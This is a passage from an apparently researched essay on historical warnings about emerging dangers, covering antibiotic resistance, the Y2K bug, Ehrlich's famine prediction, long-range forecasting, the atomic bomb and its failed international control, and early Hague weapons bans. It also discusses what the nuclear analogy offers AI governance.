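Fleming's warning still came before most of the harm, and in 1947 Britain adopted something close to his remedy. It restricted penicillin to prescription, so Mr X could no longer buy it over the counter. Fleming was right about the biology, but he expected careless patients to be the main cause of resistance, and it was already spreading among patients whose doctors had prescribed the drug. At Hammersmith Hospital in London, the bacteriologist Mary Barber found that the resistant share of staphylococcal strains rose from 12.5 to 38 per cent between April 1946 and June 1947, and reached 59 per cent in 1948. Doctors were giving penicillin to people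 who did not need it, and Barber later found that nurses picked up resistant strains soon after they started on the wards. From the early 1950s, farmers also fed antibiotics to healthy animals to make them grow faster.

For almost two decades most doctors assumed that drug companies would stay ahead of resistance by inventing new antibiotics, and for a while the companies did. In 1959 the World Health Organization (WHO) called a small meeting of experts, who could not agree on a laboratory definition of resistance. For several decades afterwards, the WHO took on no international role in monitoring resistance or guiding antibiotic use. Researchers in Japan showed that bacteria can pass resistance genes to other species, which makes resistance much harder to contain.

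The first controls on antibiotics in farming were weak. After an official report in 1969, Britain stopped farmers from using medically important antibiotics to promote growth, but vets could still prescribe the same drugs as treatment. In the United States, farming interests blocked similar bans by pointing to scientific uncertainty about the risk to people. Sweden ended the use of antibiotics to promote growth in 1986, and the European Union followed in 2006.

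The WHO adopted a global action plan on antimicrobial resistance in 2015, seventy years after Fleming's lecture. In 2024 the UN General Assembly pledged to cut deaths from resistance by 10 per cent by 2030. Fletcher reported in *Governments Asked To Recommit To Fighting Antimicrobial Resistance At Ministerial Meeting* (2026) that action was lagging far behind the pledge, and cited an estimate that resistant infections directly caused 1.27 million deaths in 2019. In December 2026 the WHO and three other international organisations launched an independent scientific panel to advise governments, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026).

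WHO's *More countries have antimicrobial resistance plans but patients still lack testing* (2026) counts 173 countries with national plans, up from 79 in 2017. Only 22 per cent of countries report that they have both funded their plan and fully carried it out, and the true share may be lower because governments assess themselves. Governments no longer need to be convinced of the danger, and most of the remaining work is in putting the plans into effect, such as by paying for laboratories and enforcing limits on antimicrobial use.

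### The Year 2000 bug

Early programmers saved scarce memory by storing years as two digits, so many programs would treat the year 2000 as 1900. Software that calculated ages, interest or expiry dates would give wrong answers or stop. The American computer scientist Robert Bemer published a warning in 1971, but few organisations did much about it until the 1990s.

The Y2K warning was much more complete than most. People knew the date to the second, and programmers understood the mechanism. The two standard repairs were to store all four digits of the year or to have the program read low numbers, such as 00 to 49, as 2000 to 2049. Programmers could also test for failures in advance by setting the clock forward on a test machine. AI Impacts judged the problem easy to solve even for people who started shortly before the deadline.

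The politics of the Year 2000 bug were easy too. A bank could repair its own software without waiting for a treaty, and it would bear much of the loss if it did nothing. Governments mainly had to repair their own systems and help firms share what they knew. In 1998 the US president set up a council to coordinate the work, and Congress gave companies some protection from lawsuits over information they shared about their repairs. Estimates of the worldwide cost of the repairs run to several hundred billion dollars.

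On 1 January 2000, very little went wrong. The American military temporarily lost the ability to process images from some spy satellites. A laboratory computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong results from screening for Down's syndrome.

People still disagree about how much of the spending was necessary. Critics point out that Italy, Russia and South Korea prepared much less and also had few failures. Defenders reply that some of these countries depended less on old software, and that all of them benefited from repairs that international suppliers had already made. Programmers found and fixed real faults, so the work certainly prevented some harm. Nobody can say how much, because no comparable country relied heavily on old software and left it unrepaired.

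### The Population Bomb

In 1968 the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich published *The Population Bomb*, which opened with the claim that "the battle to feed all of humanity is over". He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did. The book sold millions of copies. Ehrlich helped found Zero Population Growth, a campaign for smaller families, and proposed that the United States stop sending food to countries he considered beyond saving.

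The 1970s had serious famines, including one in Bangladesh, but none on that scale. New varieties of wheat and rice, with more fertiliser and irrigation, raised harvests quickly. India grew about 12 million tonnes of wheat in 1965 and 20 million in 1970, so the change was well under way when the book appeared. Birth rates also fell across most of the world. The world's population has more than doubled since 1968, but a much smaller share of people now die in famines.

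Like Malthus, Ehrlich projected the growth in demand and underestimated how far supply could change. He also gave his prediction a near date and stated it with great confidence, which made the proposed remedies look more reasonable than they were. In the book, he wrote approvingly of a proposal to sterilise Indian men who had three or more children. In 1976 and 1977 the Indian government sterilised about eight million people, many under coercion. Ehrlich did not cause this, since Indian officials had their own reasons and a population programme older than the book. But the wider alarm, which he did much to spread, helped such policies win support abroad.

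Plant breeders had been working on the new wheat in Mexico since the 1940s, so the warning is unlikely to have prompted the research that averted the famine. In 2009 Ehrlich and his wife Anne, who had worked on the book with him, argued that it had been too optimistic about the environment's long-term future.

*The Population Bomb* scored 5.99 in the AI Impacts survey, slightly above the Year 2000 bug. None of the seven criteria measures whether the prediction was correct, so a high score indicates that people acted early and with little guidance, even if they were badly mistaken.

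### How accurate long-range forecasts have been

If most forecasts made ten or more years ahead are no better than Ehrlich's, governments would be right to ignore them. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, examined the record of such forecasts for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and concluded that we can learn surprisingly little from it. Many forecasts are too vague to check, such as one from 1964 that predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Others are precise, such as one from 1980 that world population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000 (it was about 6.1 billion). Even then, it is hard to tell whether the forecaster showed skill or picked an easy question. Few forecasters stated how confident they were, and few studies compared forecasts with a simple method such as extending the existing trend.

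Better evidence came from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who asked specialists and other well-informed people for probabilities in 1988 and 1997 and waited until 2022 to score the longest forecasts. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for two topics. Participants estimated the chance that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, and that particular borders would change, within 5, 10 and 25 years.

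The researchers used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90 per cent scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event occurs and 0.81 if it doesn't. Always answering 50 per cent gives a score of 0.25.

On nuclear weapons, specialists forecast more accurately than the others, with an average score of 0.034 against 0.057 (lower is better). When specialists put the chance of a new nuclear power above 50 per cent, they were wrong 23 per cent of the time, against 45 per cent for the others. On borders, the specialists had no advantage, scoring 0.097 against 0.092. As forecasts reached further ahead, accuracy also declined about two and a half times as fast on borders as on nuclear weapons.

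The study shows that some skill at forecasting 25 years ahead is possible, which several sceptics had denied. But it had only 13 participants in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent only about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues also chose subjects that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance. By 1988 nuclear weapons had existed for more than forty years, and analysts knew which countries had reactors and hostile neighbours, whereas forecasters have no such record for a technology that nobody has built.

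The researchers caution that the specialists scored better on nuclear war because they gave it a lower probability than the others did and no war occurred. If one had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the specialists would have scored worse (0.85 against 0.73). A good record from decades without a catastrophe is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster would foresee one.

### Why the historical record misleads

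Any list of past warnings leaves out most of them. Carl Shulman, a researcher, helped draw up a list of people who had acted on predictions ten or more years ahead. In a comment on *Can we know what to do about AI?*, he cautioned that many of the examples were known because of their prescience or impact. Muehlhauser found the same bias in arguments about forecasting in general, where people list famous successes or famous failures depending on whether they think forecasting works.

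Successful prevention is hard to see because a danger that somebody averted looks much like one that was never real. Mistaken warnings are forgotten because people have little reason to remember them, unless, like Ehrlich's, they sold millions of copies. Correct warnings can be forgotten too. In 1954 the British doctor Lindsey Batten told colleagues that they might "come to the end of antibiotics". Zimmer (2016), writing for the health news site STAT, describes Batten and like-minded scientists as right, ignored and now mostly forgotten.

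An invented example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose people issue 100 warnings, of which 20 are correct. Governments act on ten of the correct warnings and prevent the harm, but ignore the other ten, which end in disaster. A historian later finds eight of the disasters, three of the successes and four of the 80 false alarms. Eleven of these 15 cases are correct warnings, so the historian would conclude that warnings are right 73 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 20 per cent. The historian would also conclude that prevention worked in three of the eleven correct cases, or 27 per cent, when it worked in half of all 20.

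The AI Impacts survey cannot show whether prescient efforts are rare or tend to fail, which was the group's original question. Its leads came from what people remembered or could find online, and half an hour of research is rarely enough to uncover a forgotten success.

Researchers can avoid the problem by recording forecasts in advance and scoring all of them, as Tetlock did, but they have to wait for the results. In 1997 his participants also estimated the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Their average estimates were about 30 per cent within 50 years and 40 per cent within a century, so the longest forecast runs until 2097.

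## The atomic bomb: early warning, failed control, late treaty

The atomic bomb is one of the best-documented cases of a weapon that people described before anyone could build it. H. G. Wells wrote about atomic bombs in his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*. In the story, scientists make ordinary elements radioactive in 1933, industry starts running on atomic energy, and a world war in 1956 ruins the major cities and leads to a world government. Wells's date for the scientific discovery was right to within about a year, but his bombs work by an invented process and go on exploding for days, so no government could have used the novel to prepare.

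### Szilard's patent

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, read the novel in Berlin in 1932 and regarded it as no more than fiction. He explained what changed his mind in *Reminiscences* (Szilard, 1968), which his widow helped edit from tape recordings after his death. In September 1933, after fleeing to London, he read that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist at the time, had dismissed talk of atomic power as "moonshine". While crossing a street, Szilard thought of a way to produce it.

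His idea was the nuclear chain reaction. Neutrons have no electric charge, so nothing repels them as they approach the nucleus of an atom. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two could cause two more reactions, then four, then eight. After 80 doublings there would be about 1.2 × 10²⁴ reactions, roughly one for every atom in half a kilogram of uranium.

Szilard didn't know which element would behave like this, or whether any would. He applied for a British patent on the idea in 1934, eleven years before the first atomic bomb. By 1936 he had assigned it to the Admiralty, the department that ran the navy, because British law let an inventor keep a patent secret only by giving it to the government. The Patent Office did not publish it until 1949.

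Szilard recalled that he wanted to hide the idea because he knew from Wells what it could lead to. The historian Alex Wellerstein told Grace, in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), that Szilard was trying to interest the British military. On his blog, Restricted Data, Wellerstein goes through the patent and says it describes neither a bomb nor really a reactor. In one of Szilard's examples, a carbon nucleus absorbs a bound pair of neutrons and releases a single neutron, which a beryllium nucleus absorbs, releasing another pair. Each reaction leads to only one more, so the reactions don't multiply, and nobody had ever observed such neutron pairs. Szilard did mention a reaction that multiplies, but he had no evidence that any element could sustain it. Wellerstein thinks that physicists in 1934 could reasonably have dismissed him as something of a crank.

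Katja Grace, who conducted the interview, published a study of Szilard in 2015 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from advanced AI. According to *New report*, MIRI's summary of her conclusions, it is unclear whether Szilard meant the patent to keep nuclear technology secret or to bring it to the military's attention, but it did neither.

The Szilard case scored highest in the AI Impacts survey largely because he acted so early. If Wellerstein is right, a careful official would have had little reason to believe him before 1939, so the credible part of his warning came only about six years before the bomb. Szilard complained in 1935 that action would seem premature to most people until it was too late, which is close to the dilemma Collingridge described 45 years later.

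### The campaign for secrecy

In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, the splitting of uranium nuclei when neutrons hit them. That month Szilard, who had failed to find a suitable element, wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw his patent. He heard about fission in January and cancelled the letter.

Szilard's five years of thinking about a chain reaction gave him a head start of only a few days. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) counts only two people who had thought of a neutron chain reaction in the previous six years, Szilard and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau. Once the news of fission was out, three more physicists thought of it within about a week. One was Enrico Fermi, who had just arrived at Columbia University in New York. Szilard wanted to ask him to keep the idea secret but was in bed with a cold.

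When Szilard's request reached Fermi, Fermi answered "Nuts!" and explained that he put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10 per cent. Isidor Rabi, a colleague, replied that 10 per cent is not a remote possibility if people may die of it. Szilard later said that both he and Fermi wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that a chain reaction would work and taking precautions.

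In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), the historian Spencer Weart used private papers and interviews to reconstruct what followed. On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, whose laboratory was likely to investigate the same question. He said that physicists might need to stop publishing and that a cable would follow if they agreed. Weeks passed without a cable, and Fermi wrote to Paris without mentioning secrecy. In March the French group reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

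The Columbia physicists had found the same thing, and Fermi had reluctantly agreed to ask an American journal to hold their papers. At the end of March, Szilard and the Austrian physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a full proposal. Physicists would still send papers to journals, which would record who made each discovery first but delay printing. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange results privately. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan, other American groups promised to cooperate, and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr agreed to it, though he doubted it would work.

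Joliot-Curie refused. He believed in open science, and he and his colleagues thought a bomb was many years away if it was possible at all. They feared that if a rival published first, they would struggle to raise money for nuclear power research. As far as they knew, only two refugees were behind the plan, and they doubted that everyone would keep to it. An inaccurate American press release had also convinced them that the main result was already public.

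On 22 April the French physicists published an estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but either number would be enough for a chain reaction. The physicist George Thomson decided to warn the British government. Three scientists in Germany wrote to the education ministry and the War Office, and a secret meeting on fission took place within a week. The French paper may also have prompted Soviet physicists to write to their Academy of Sciences. Weart judges that the secrecy campaign came "within an inch of success" before it failed disastrously.

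Complete silence might have delayed the government programmes by months, but probably not by years. Fission was already widely known, and Ord considers the chain reaction very easy to discover from there.

Secrecy worked better in 1940, when Szilard was asking for less. He held back his own paper on how to build a reactor and persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to withhold one that pointed the way to plutonium, the material later used in the Nagasaki bomb. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep quiet about how few neutrons carbon absorbs, but a senior colleague persuaded him. German scientists later mismeasured the same quantity, so they gave up on carbon as a reactor material and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. In the summer of 1940, the physicist Gregory Breit wrote to journal editors and set up a committee to screen papers on fission, without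 government help.

Grace concluded that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project, but that this may not have mattered much because the project fell far behind the American one for unrelated reasons.

### The letter to Roosevelt

In July 1939 Szilard began to worry that Germany would buy uranium from the Belgian Congo. He remembered that Albert Einstein knew the queen of Belgium, so he went to ask Einstein to warn the Belgians. Alexander Sachs, an economist with access to the White House, persuaded Szilard to approach President Franklin Roosevelt instead. Einstein signed a letter to Roosevelt on 2 August, and Sachs delivered it in October.

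Roosevelt appointed a small committee under Lyman Briggs, the director of a government standards laboratory. It promised $6,000, mostly for graphite, and the money arrived the following spring. Szilard recalled that between the end of June 1939 and the spring of 1940 nobody in the United States ran an experiment on a chain reaction in natural uranium.

Wellerstein disputes the usual account, repeated in Physics World's *Leo Szilard*, that the letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb. He told Grace that by 1941 the Americans had concluded that a bomb was probably too difficult to be worth the effort. British scientists then reported that the United States could build one fairly easily, but Briggs did not pass their report on. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew over to find out why nobody had replied. He and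 others convinced Vannevar Bush, who ran American military research, and Bush took control of the work and expanded it. Ord calculates that the United States spent about $15 million in the three years before this commitment and $1.8 billion in the three years after it, or 120 times as much.

The letter therefore contributed little. It led to a committee that another part of the government would probably have set up anyway, and Wellerstein doubts that the bomb would have come much later without it. He admits that this is speculative, since the committee may have recruited scientists who would otherwise have done other war work. Grace also concludes that the committee does not seem to have caused the later acceleration.

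Bush forecast the timing well but underestimated the cost. In late 1942 he expected to spend $400 million and to start producing bombs around the beginning of 1945. The first was ready that July, and the project cost about $2 billion.

### Warnings that speed up what they warn of

The British report that persuaded Bush also began with a warning from refugees. In early 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, worked out that a bomb would need only a small amount of uranium-235, the rare form that fissions most easily. They estimated that it could explode with the force of 1,000 tons of dynamite, which the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* calls very conservative. They told the British government that Germany might already be working on such a weapon, that no shelter would protect people from it, and that the best defence was the ability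 to retaliate with a similar bomb. The government formed a committee, whose report in the summer of 1941 led to the American decision.

All these refugees wanted to prevent a world in which only Hitler had the bomb. But anyone who warns a government that a weapon is possible also tells it that the weapon is worth trying to build, and if the fear is that an enemy will build it first, the obvious response is to work faster. The German scientists who wrote to their own War Office in 1939 made much the same argument.

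Only the Allies turned out to be making a serious effort to build a bomb during the war. In 1942 the German army decided that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war and gave up direct control of the research. By late 1944 Allied intelligence had good evidence that Germany had no bomb, yet the Manhattan Project carried on, and in August 1945 the United States used atomic bombs against Japan. The bombings led Stalin to accelerate the Soviet programme, which had been small until then. Soviet spies had been copying American and British work throughout the war, so the refugees' warnings indirectly helped the Soviet Union too.

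This does not mean they were wrong to speak. Nobody in Britain could know in 1940 that the German effort would stall, and if it had not, silence would have been reckless. Others might have reached the same conclusions within a year or two. The case suggests that warnings are most likely to backfire when people also want to own the thing they fear. Fleming's warning about penicillin carried no such risk, because nobody gains from resistant bacteria. People who worried about AI, by contrast, went on to found some of the leading AI companies.

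### Plans for international control

Several scientists foresaw a postwar arms race before anyone had tested an atomic bomb. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces the scientists' proposals.

Bohr met the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August. He wanted them to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and start negotiating before the weapon was ready. He argued that only international control could prevent an arms race, but did not explain how inspections would work or what would happen to existing weapons. Bohr left the meeting with Roosevelt believing he had made an impression, but Roosevelt had mainly concluded that Bohr might be a security risk.

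In September 1944 Bush and James Conant, another senior science administrator, advised the secretary of war that other countries could catch up within four years. They suggested sharing scientific knowledge but not manufacturing details, and having an international body send inspectors. Their forecast was much more accurate than the later ones that guided policy. American intelligence came to expect a Soviet bomb in about 1953, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949.

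In June 1945, a committee of scientists in Chicago that included Szilard wrote the Franck report. They predicted that a surprise atomic attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for international control and set off an arms race. They proposed first demonstrating the bomb to other countries in an uninhabited place. A panel of four leading physicists, including Fermi, told the government that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. In August, the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

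The attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki opened what political scientists call a policy window, a short period in which politically impossible measures become possible. The public had just lived through a war and knew what the next one might look like. Governments were already founding new international bodies, including the United Nations (UN), and scientists had gained prestige and organised to use it. In December 1945 the Soviet Union agreed to a UN commission on atomic energy.

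### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, the most detailed American plan, appeared in March 1946. It was named after Dean Acheson, a State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who had run a public electricity company, but J. Robert Oppenheimer and a few other consultants did most of the work. They started from the view that inspection alone would fail. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, so inspectors would have to judge what its owner intended.

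The consultants proposed taking the dangerous activities away from governments. A UN Atomic Development Authority would own the world's uranium mines and refineries and run every plant that could produce material for a bomb. A country that wanted nuclear electricity would build its own power station under licence. The authority would inspect the station from time to time and supply it with "denatured" fuel, which the consultants believed nobody could use in a weapon.

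The authority would spread its plants across several countries, so no country would have a monopoly if the system collapsed. Any government that wanted a bomb would first have to seize a plant, which would alert everyone else. The authority would also do its own research, including on weapons. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, explains that the consultants wanted the authority at the forefront of the science because a body that only enforced rules would fail to recognise new threats.

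Some of the technical assumptions were wrong. Denaturing does not work, and uranium proved too common for anyone to control every mine. The plan also favored the United States, which would hand over its bombs only in the final stage. The consultants set no date for it to stop making new ones.

### Baruch and Gromyko

President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the UN, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" and rewrote the plan. In his version, presented in June 1946, private companies would keep much of the mining and refining. Violators would face swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack, and no member of the UN Security Council could use its veto to protect them. As a first step, the Soviet Union would have to let outsiders survey its uranium and atomic facilities.

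Truman's own commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, pointed out that the Soviets' only bargaining advantages were that the Americans didn't know how far they had progressed or how much uranium they had. Baruch was asking them to reveal both before the United States gave up anything. Wallace and Acheson also thought the argument over the veto was pointless, because if a major power broke the agreement, the others would be free to respond as they liked, including by going to war.

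Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months. Each government would punish violations under its own laws, and the Security Council would keep its veto. Only the United States had bombs, so it alone would have had to disarm, with no reliable way to check what the Soviet Union was doing. In December the UN commission voted for Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not go ahead without Soviet support.

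### Whether control could have succeeded

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that several causes were each enough to make international control fail. The hardest to remove was a conflict between transparency and security. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them where Soviet plants were and what to bomb. The transition to international control also had to happen in stages, and every possible sequence favoured one side.

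Neither government wanted an agreement enough to accept these risks. After August 1945 Stalin was fully committed to building a bomb and would not tolerate foreign inspectors. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up the bomb. Many American officials thought they needed the bomb to defend Europe, and few looked more than about ten years ahead. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, compared American and Soviet industry to a car and an ox-cart. Much of the public believed in a single "atomic secret" that the country could keep. But the government had published a technical history of the project a few days after Hiroshima, and the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies of it in translation.

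Zaidi and Dafoe therefore doubt that better-informed policymaking would have changed the result. They list a few circumstances that might have, including equal military power and policymakers with much more foresight about an arms race. They also cite the historian Vladislav Zubok, who speculated that if Stalin had died in autumn 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating. Shane Maddock is more critical of the American side and suggests that Baruch designed his plan as propaganda. Oppenheimer blamed the Soviets for much of the failure, but in 1948 he also criticised the United States for relying on UN debates instead of negotiating directly with Soviet leaders.

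These arguments concern 1945 and 1946 and apply less well to Bohr's proposal. In the summer of 1944 the United States had no bombs to surrender, it was still allied with the Soviet Union, and Stalin had not yet made the bomb a priority. An early approach might still have failed for the same reasons, since Stalin distrusted foreigners and already knew about the project from his spies. But the Americans would have risked little by trying, because the project was hardly a secret from him anymore.

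The chance of agreeing on international control was also shrinking by the time there was a detailed plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946. In February and March, the Canadian government exposed a Soviet spy ring, Soviet troops stayed in Iran past the date set for their withdrawal, and Churchill gave his "Iron Curtain" speech.

Foresight about the arms race also produced terrible advice. Between 1945 and 1949, several American generals favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could build a bomb. According to someone who heard one of his speeches, the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for this too, saying that a far worse nuclear war was otherwise certain. No such war has happened, but confidence that it would made an extreme remedy look reasonable, as Ehrlich's certainty about famine did.

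### The IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The institutions that emerged were much weaker than the authority Oppenheimer had proposed. In 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace, under which the United States would share civilian nuclear technology with countries that promised not to build weapons. The proposal led to the creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957. IAEA inspectors check that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, but the agency does not own mines or run reactors.

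Summerscales notes that Atoms for Peace partly backfired, because some countries it helped later used what they had learned to build bombs. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. It recognises five nuclear powers, the countries that had tested a weapon before 1967. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA inspections. In return they get access to civilian technology and a promise from the five to negotiate towards disarmament.

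| Event | Date | Time before or after the first bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Wells's novel | 1914 | 31 years before |
| Szilard's patent application | 1934 | 11 years before |
| Discovery of fission | December 1938 | 6½ years before |
| Bohr's memorandum to Roosevelt | July 1944 | 1 year before |
| First test | July 1945 | – |
| Acheson-Lilienthal report | March 1946 | 8 months after |
| First Soviet test | August 1949 | 4 years after |
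| IAEA founded | 1957 | 12 years after |
| NPT opened for signature | 1968 | 23 years after |

The lead time from the discovery of fission to the bomb was six and a half years, but governments took almost thirty years from that discovery to agree on a treaty. By the rule of thumb given earlier, they were never close to being ready. Before the treaty, the two superpowers' arsenals grew from fewer than 20 warheads in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959, and Britain, France and China built their own.

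An earlier warning probably would not have helped. Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at the think tank RAND, argues that the NPT became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the weapons from spreading. If he is right, the arms race that the scientists wanted to prevent also made the treaty acceptable.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty's record is better than many people expected. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. At the start of 2026, nine countries had them. South Africa dismantled its bombs and joined the treaty in 1991, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the weapons they had inherited from the Soviet Union. The treaty is only part of the reason, since bombs are expensive and many countries that could have built them rely on American protection instead. But it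 made inspections normal, and a government that wants a bomb now has to deceive inspectors, withdraw from the treaty or never join it.

Governments also revised the system when it failed. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a member of the treaty, had run a secret weapons programme, partly at sites it had never declared. In 1997 the IAEA introduced an agreement that gives inspectors wider access, although countries can choose whether to sign it.

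The disarmament half of the bargain has fared worse. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Members failed to agree on a final statement at their review conferences in 2015 and 2022. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iran, a treaty member, and Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Glaser (2025) reported in *How Scientists and Engineers Can Help Shape Technologies* that the number of nuclear weapons in the world was rising for the first time since the Cold War.

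### The nuclear analogy for AI

AI governance researchers draw on this history more often than almost any other. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from the analogy. Some study the scientists and diplomats of the 1940s, while others borrow ideas about deterrence, propose bodies modelled on the IAEA or apply the safety rules of nuclear power stations to AI developers. The table lists the main differences these researchers point to between nuclear technology and AI, including several from Zaidi and Dafoe.

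| | Nuclear weapons in the 1940s | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Governments | Mostly private companies |
| Uses | Weapons, with civilian power still uncertain | Many uses across the economy |
| Evidence of danger | Two destroyed cities | No comparable event, and experts disagree about the risks |
| What inspectors can look for | Uranium, large plants and test explosions | Software that people can copy, and the chips that run it |
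| Value of getting further ahead | Levels off once a country can retaliate after any attack | No obvious limit |

The differences are especially a problem for proposals to create an "IAEA for AI". Nuclear inspectors measure a radioactive material that takes enormous effort to produce, whereas anyone who obtains the file of a trained AI model can copy it. Many researchers therefore look to advanced computer chips as a closer equivalent to uranium, because chips are physical objects and come from a few suppliers. But chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and controlling them does little about models that developers have already released.

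Hatz argues that comparing AI with the atomic bomb can be useful even where the two differ. The comparison gives researchers a vocabulary for rivalry between states, and the Acheson-Lilienthal report makes equally radical proposals for AI easier to discuss. Boudreaux concludes from the failure of Baruch's plan that a country's rivals will not see an agreement as fair if it locks in that country's lead. Ord concludes from the success of Soviet spies that an AI developer cannot count on secrecy to give it time for last-minute safety work.

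The review is weaker evidence that the analogy is good, because Hatz included only works that engaged with nuclear history and made recommendations about AI. That leaves out people who considered the comparison and found nothing to recommend. Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that the attempt at international control is a single case, so researchers can learn more from how people reasoned and negotiated than from the failure itself.

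Mauricio Baker, whose work is among the 43, is more hopeful about inspection. He argues that checking compliance with an AI treaty could become about as manageable as it was for nuclear weapons if inspectors concentrate on chips and engineers develop the methods beforehand. The IAEA opened without that preparation. Los Alamos, the laboratory that had designed the bomb, started its programme to develop measuring instruments for inspectors only in the mid-1960s, several years later.

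## Weapons banned before they were used

Diplomats at The Hague in 1899 and in Vienna in 1995 tried to ban weapons that no army yet relied on. This ought to be easier than controlling a weapon that one side already has, the problem Baruch and Gromyko argued over, because governments have less to give up. The Hague bans on bombing from balloons and on gas shells had failed by 1915, but the Vienna ban on lasers designed to blind people has held for about thirty years.

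### The balloon declaration

Tsar Nicholas II of Russia called the 1899 Hague conference to limit the cost and cruelty of war. His government proposed a ban on discharging projectiles or explosives "from balloons or by similar means", according to *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons, 1899*, a note on the Swedish legal website lagen.nu. Armies had used balloons on a small scale, mostly to observe the enemy. Austria had tried to bomb Venice from unmanned balloons in 1849, with little success. People were already speculating about aircraft.

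The delegates first considered a permanent ban. William Crozier, an American army officer, persuaded them to limit it to five years. He argued that a balloon nobody could steer would drop its bombs on soldiers and civilians alike, but that a future airship might hit decisive targets and so shorten wars. In *Declaration (IV,1)*, the parties agreed to prohibit "for a term of five years" the launching of explosives from balloons "or by other new methods of a similar nature". On a natural reading, the last phrase covered aeroplanes, which the Wright brothers first flew four years later.

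The ban took effect in September 1900 and expired in September 1905. No army broke it, but none had an aircraft that could carry bombs to a chosen target. When governments met again at The Hague in 1907, airships could be steered and several armies wanted them. The conference renewed the ban until the end of a third peace conference (UK Foreign Office, *International Declaration Prohibiting the Discharge of Projectiles and Explosives from Balloons*, 1910). France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia either did not sign or did not ratify. According to lagen.nu, progress in flying had made the great powers cautious. Britain, which had stayed out in 1899, ratified the renewal in 1909. As an island with a strong navy, it had good reason to fear airships. The third conference never met, so the 1907 declaration is formally still in force.

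In 1911 Italy invaded Libya, then part of the Ottoman Empire. On 1 November Lieutenant Giulio Gavotti flew over Ottoman camps near Tripoli and dropped four small bombs by hand, the first bombing from an aeroplane. UK Parliament's *International Declaration Prohibiting the Discharge of Projectiles and Explosives from Balloons* lists Turkey as a party but not Italy. The declaration applied only in wars between its parties, so Gavotti did not break it. For the same reason it did not protect Liège from German airships in August 1914, or British towns the following January.

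The 1907 conference also tried and failed to make the ban permanent, but delegates added the words "by whatever means" to an existing rule against bombarding undefended towns. The great powers could accept this more easily because it left them free to bomb everything else, and a government could usually find a reason to call an enemy town defended.

### The gas declaration

*Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, also signed in 1899, committed its parties not to use "projectiles the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". It had no time limit, although any party could leave with a year's notice. No army was using such shells at the time. Alfred Thayer Mahan, a naval strategist in the American delegation, objected that delegates could not judge a weapon nobody had seen. He also doubted that gas was any crueller than torpedoing a ship at night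 and drowning its crew. The United States never joined. Britain joined in August 1907, in a letter that the UK Foreign Office (1907) published.

The delegates included the word "sole" to avoid banning ordinary explosive shells, which also give off poisonous fumes when they burst. But the declaration did not cover shells that spread gas and also had another purpose, or gas released without a shell.

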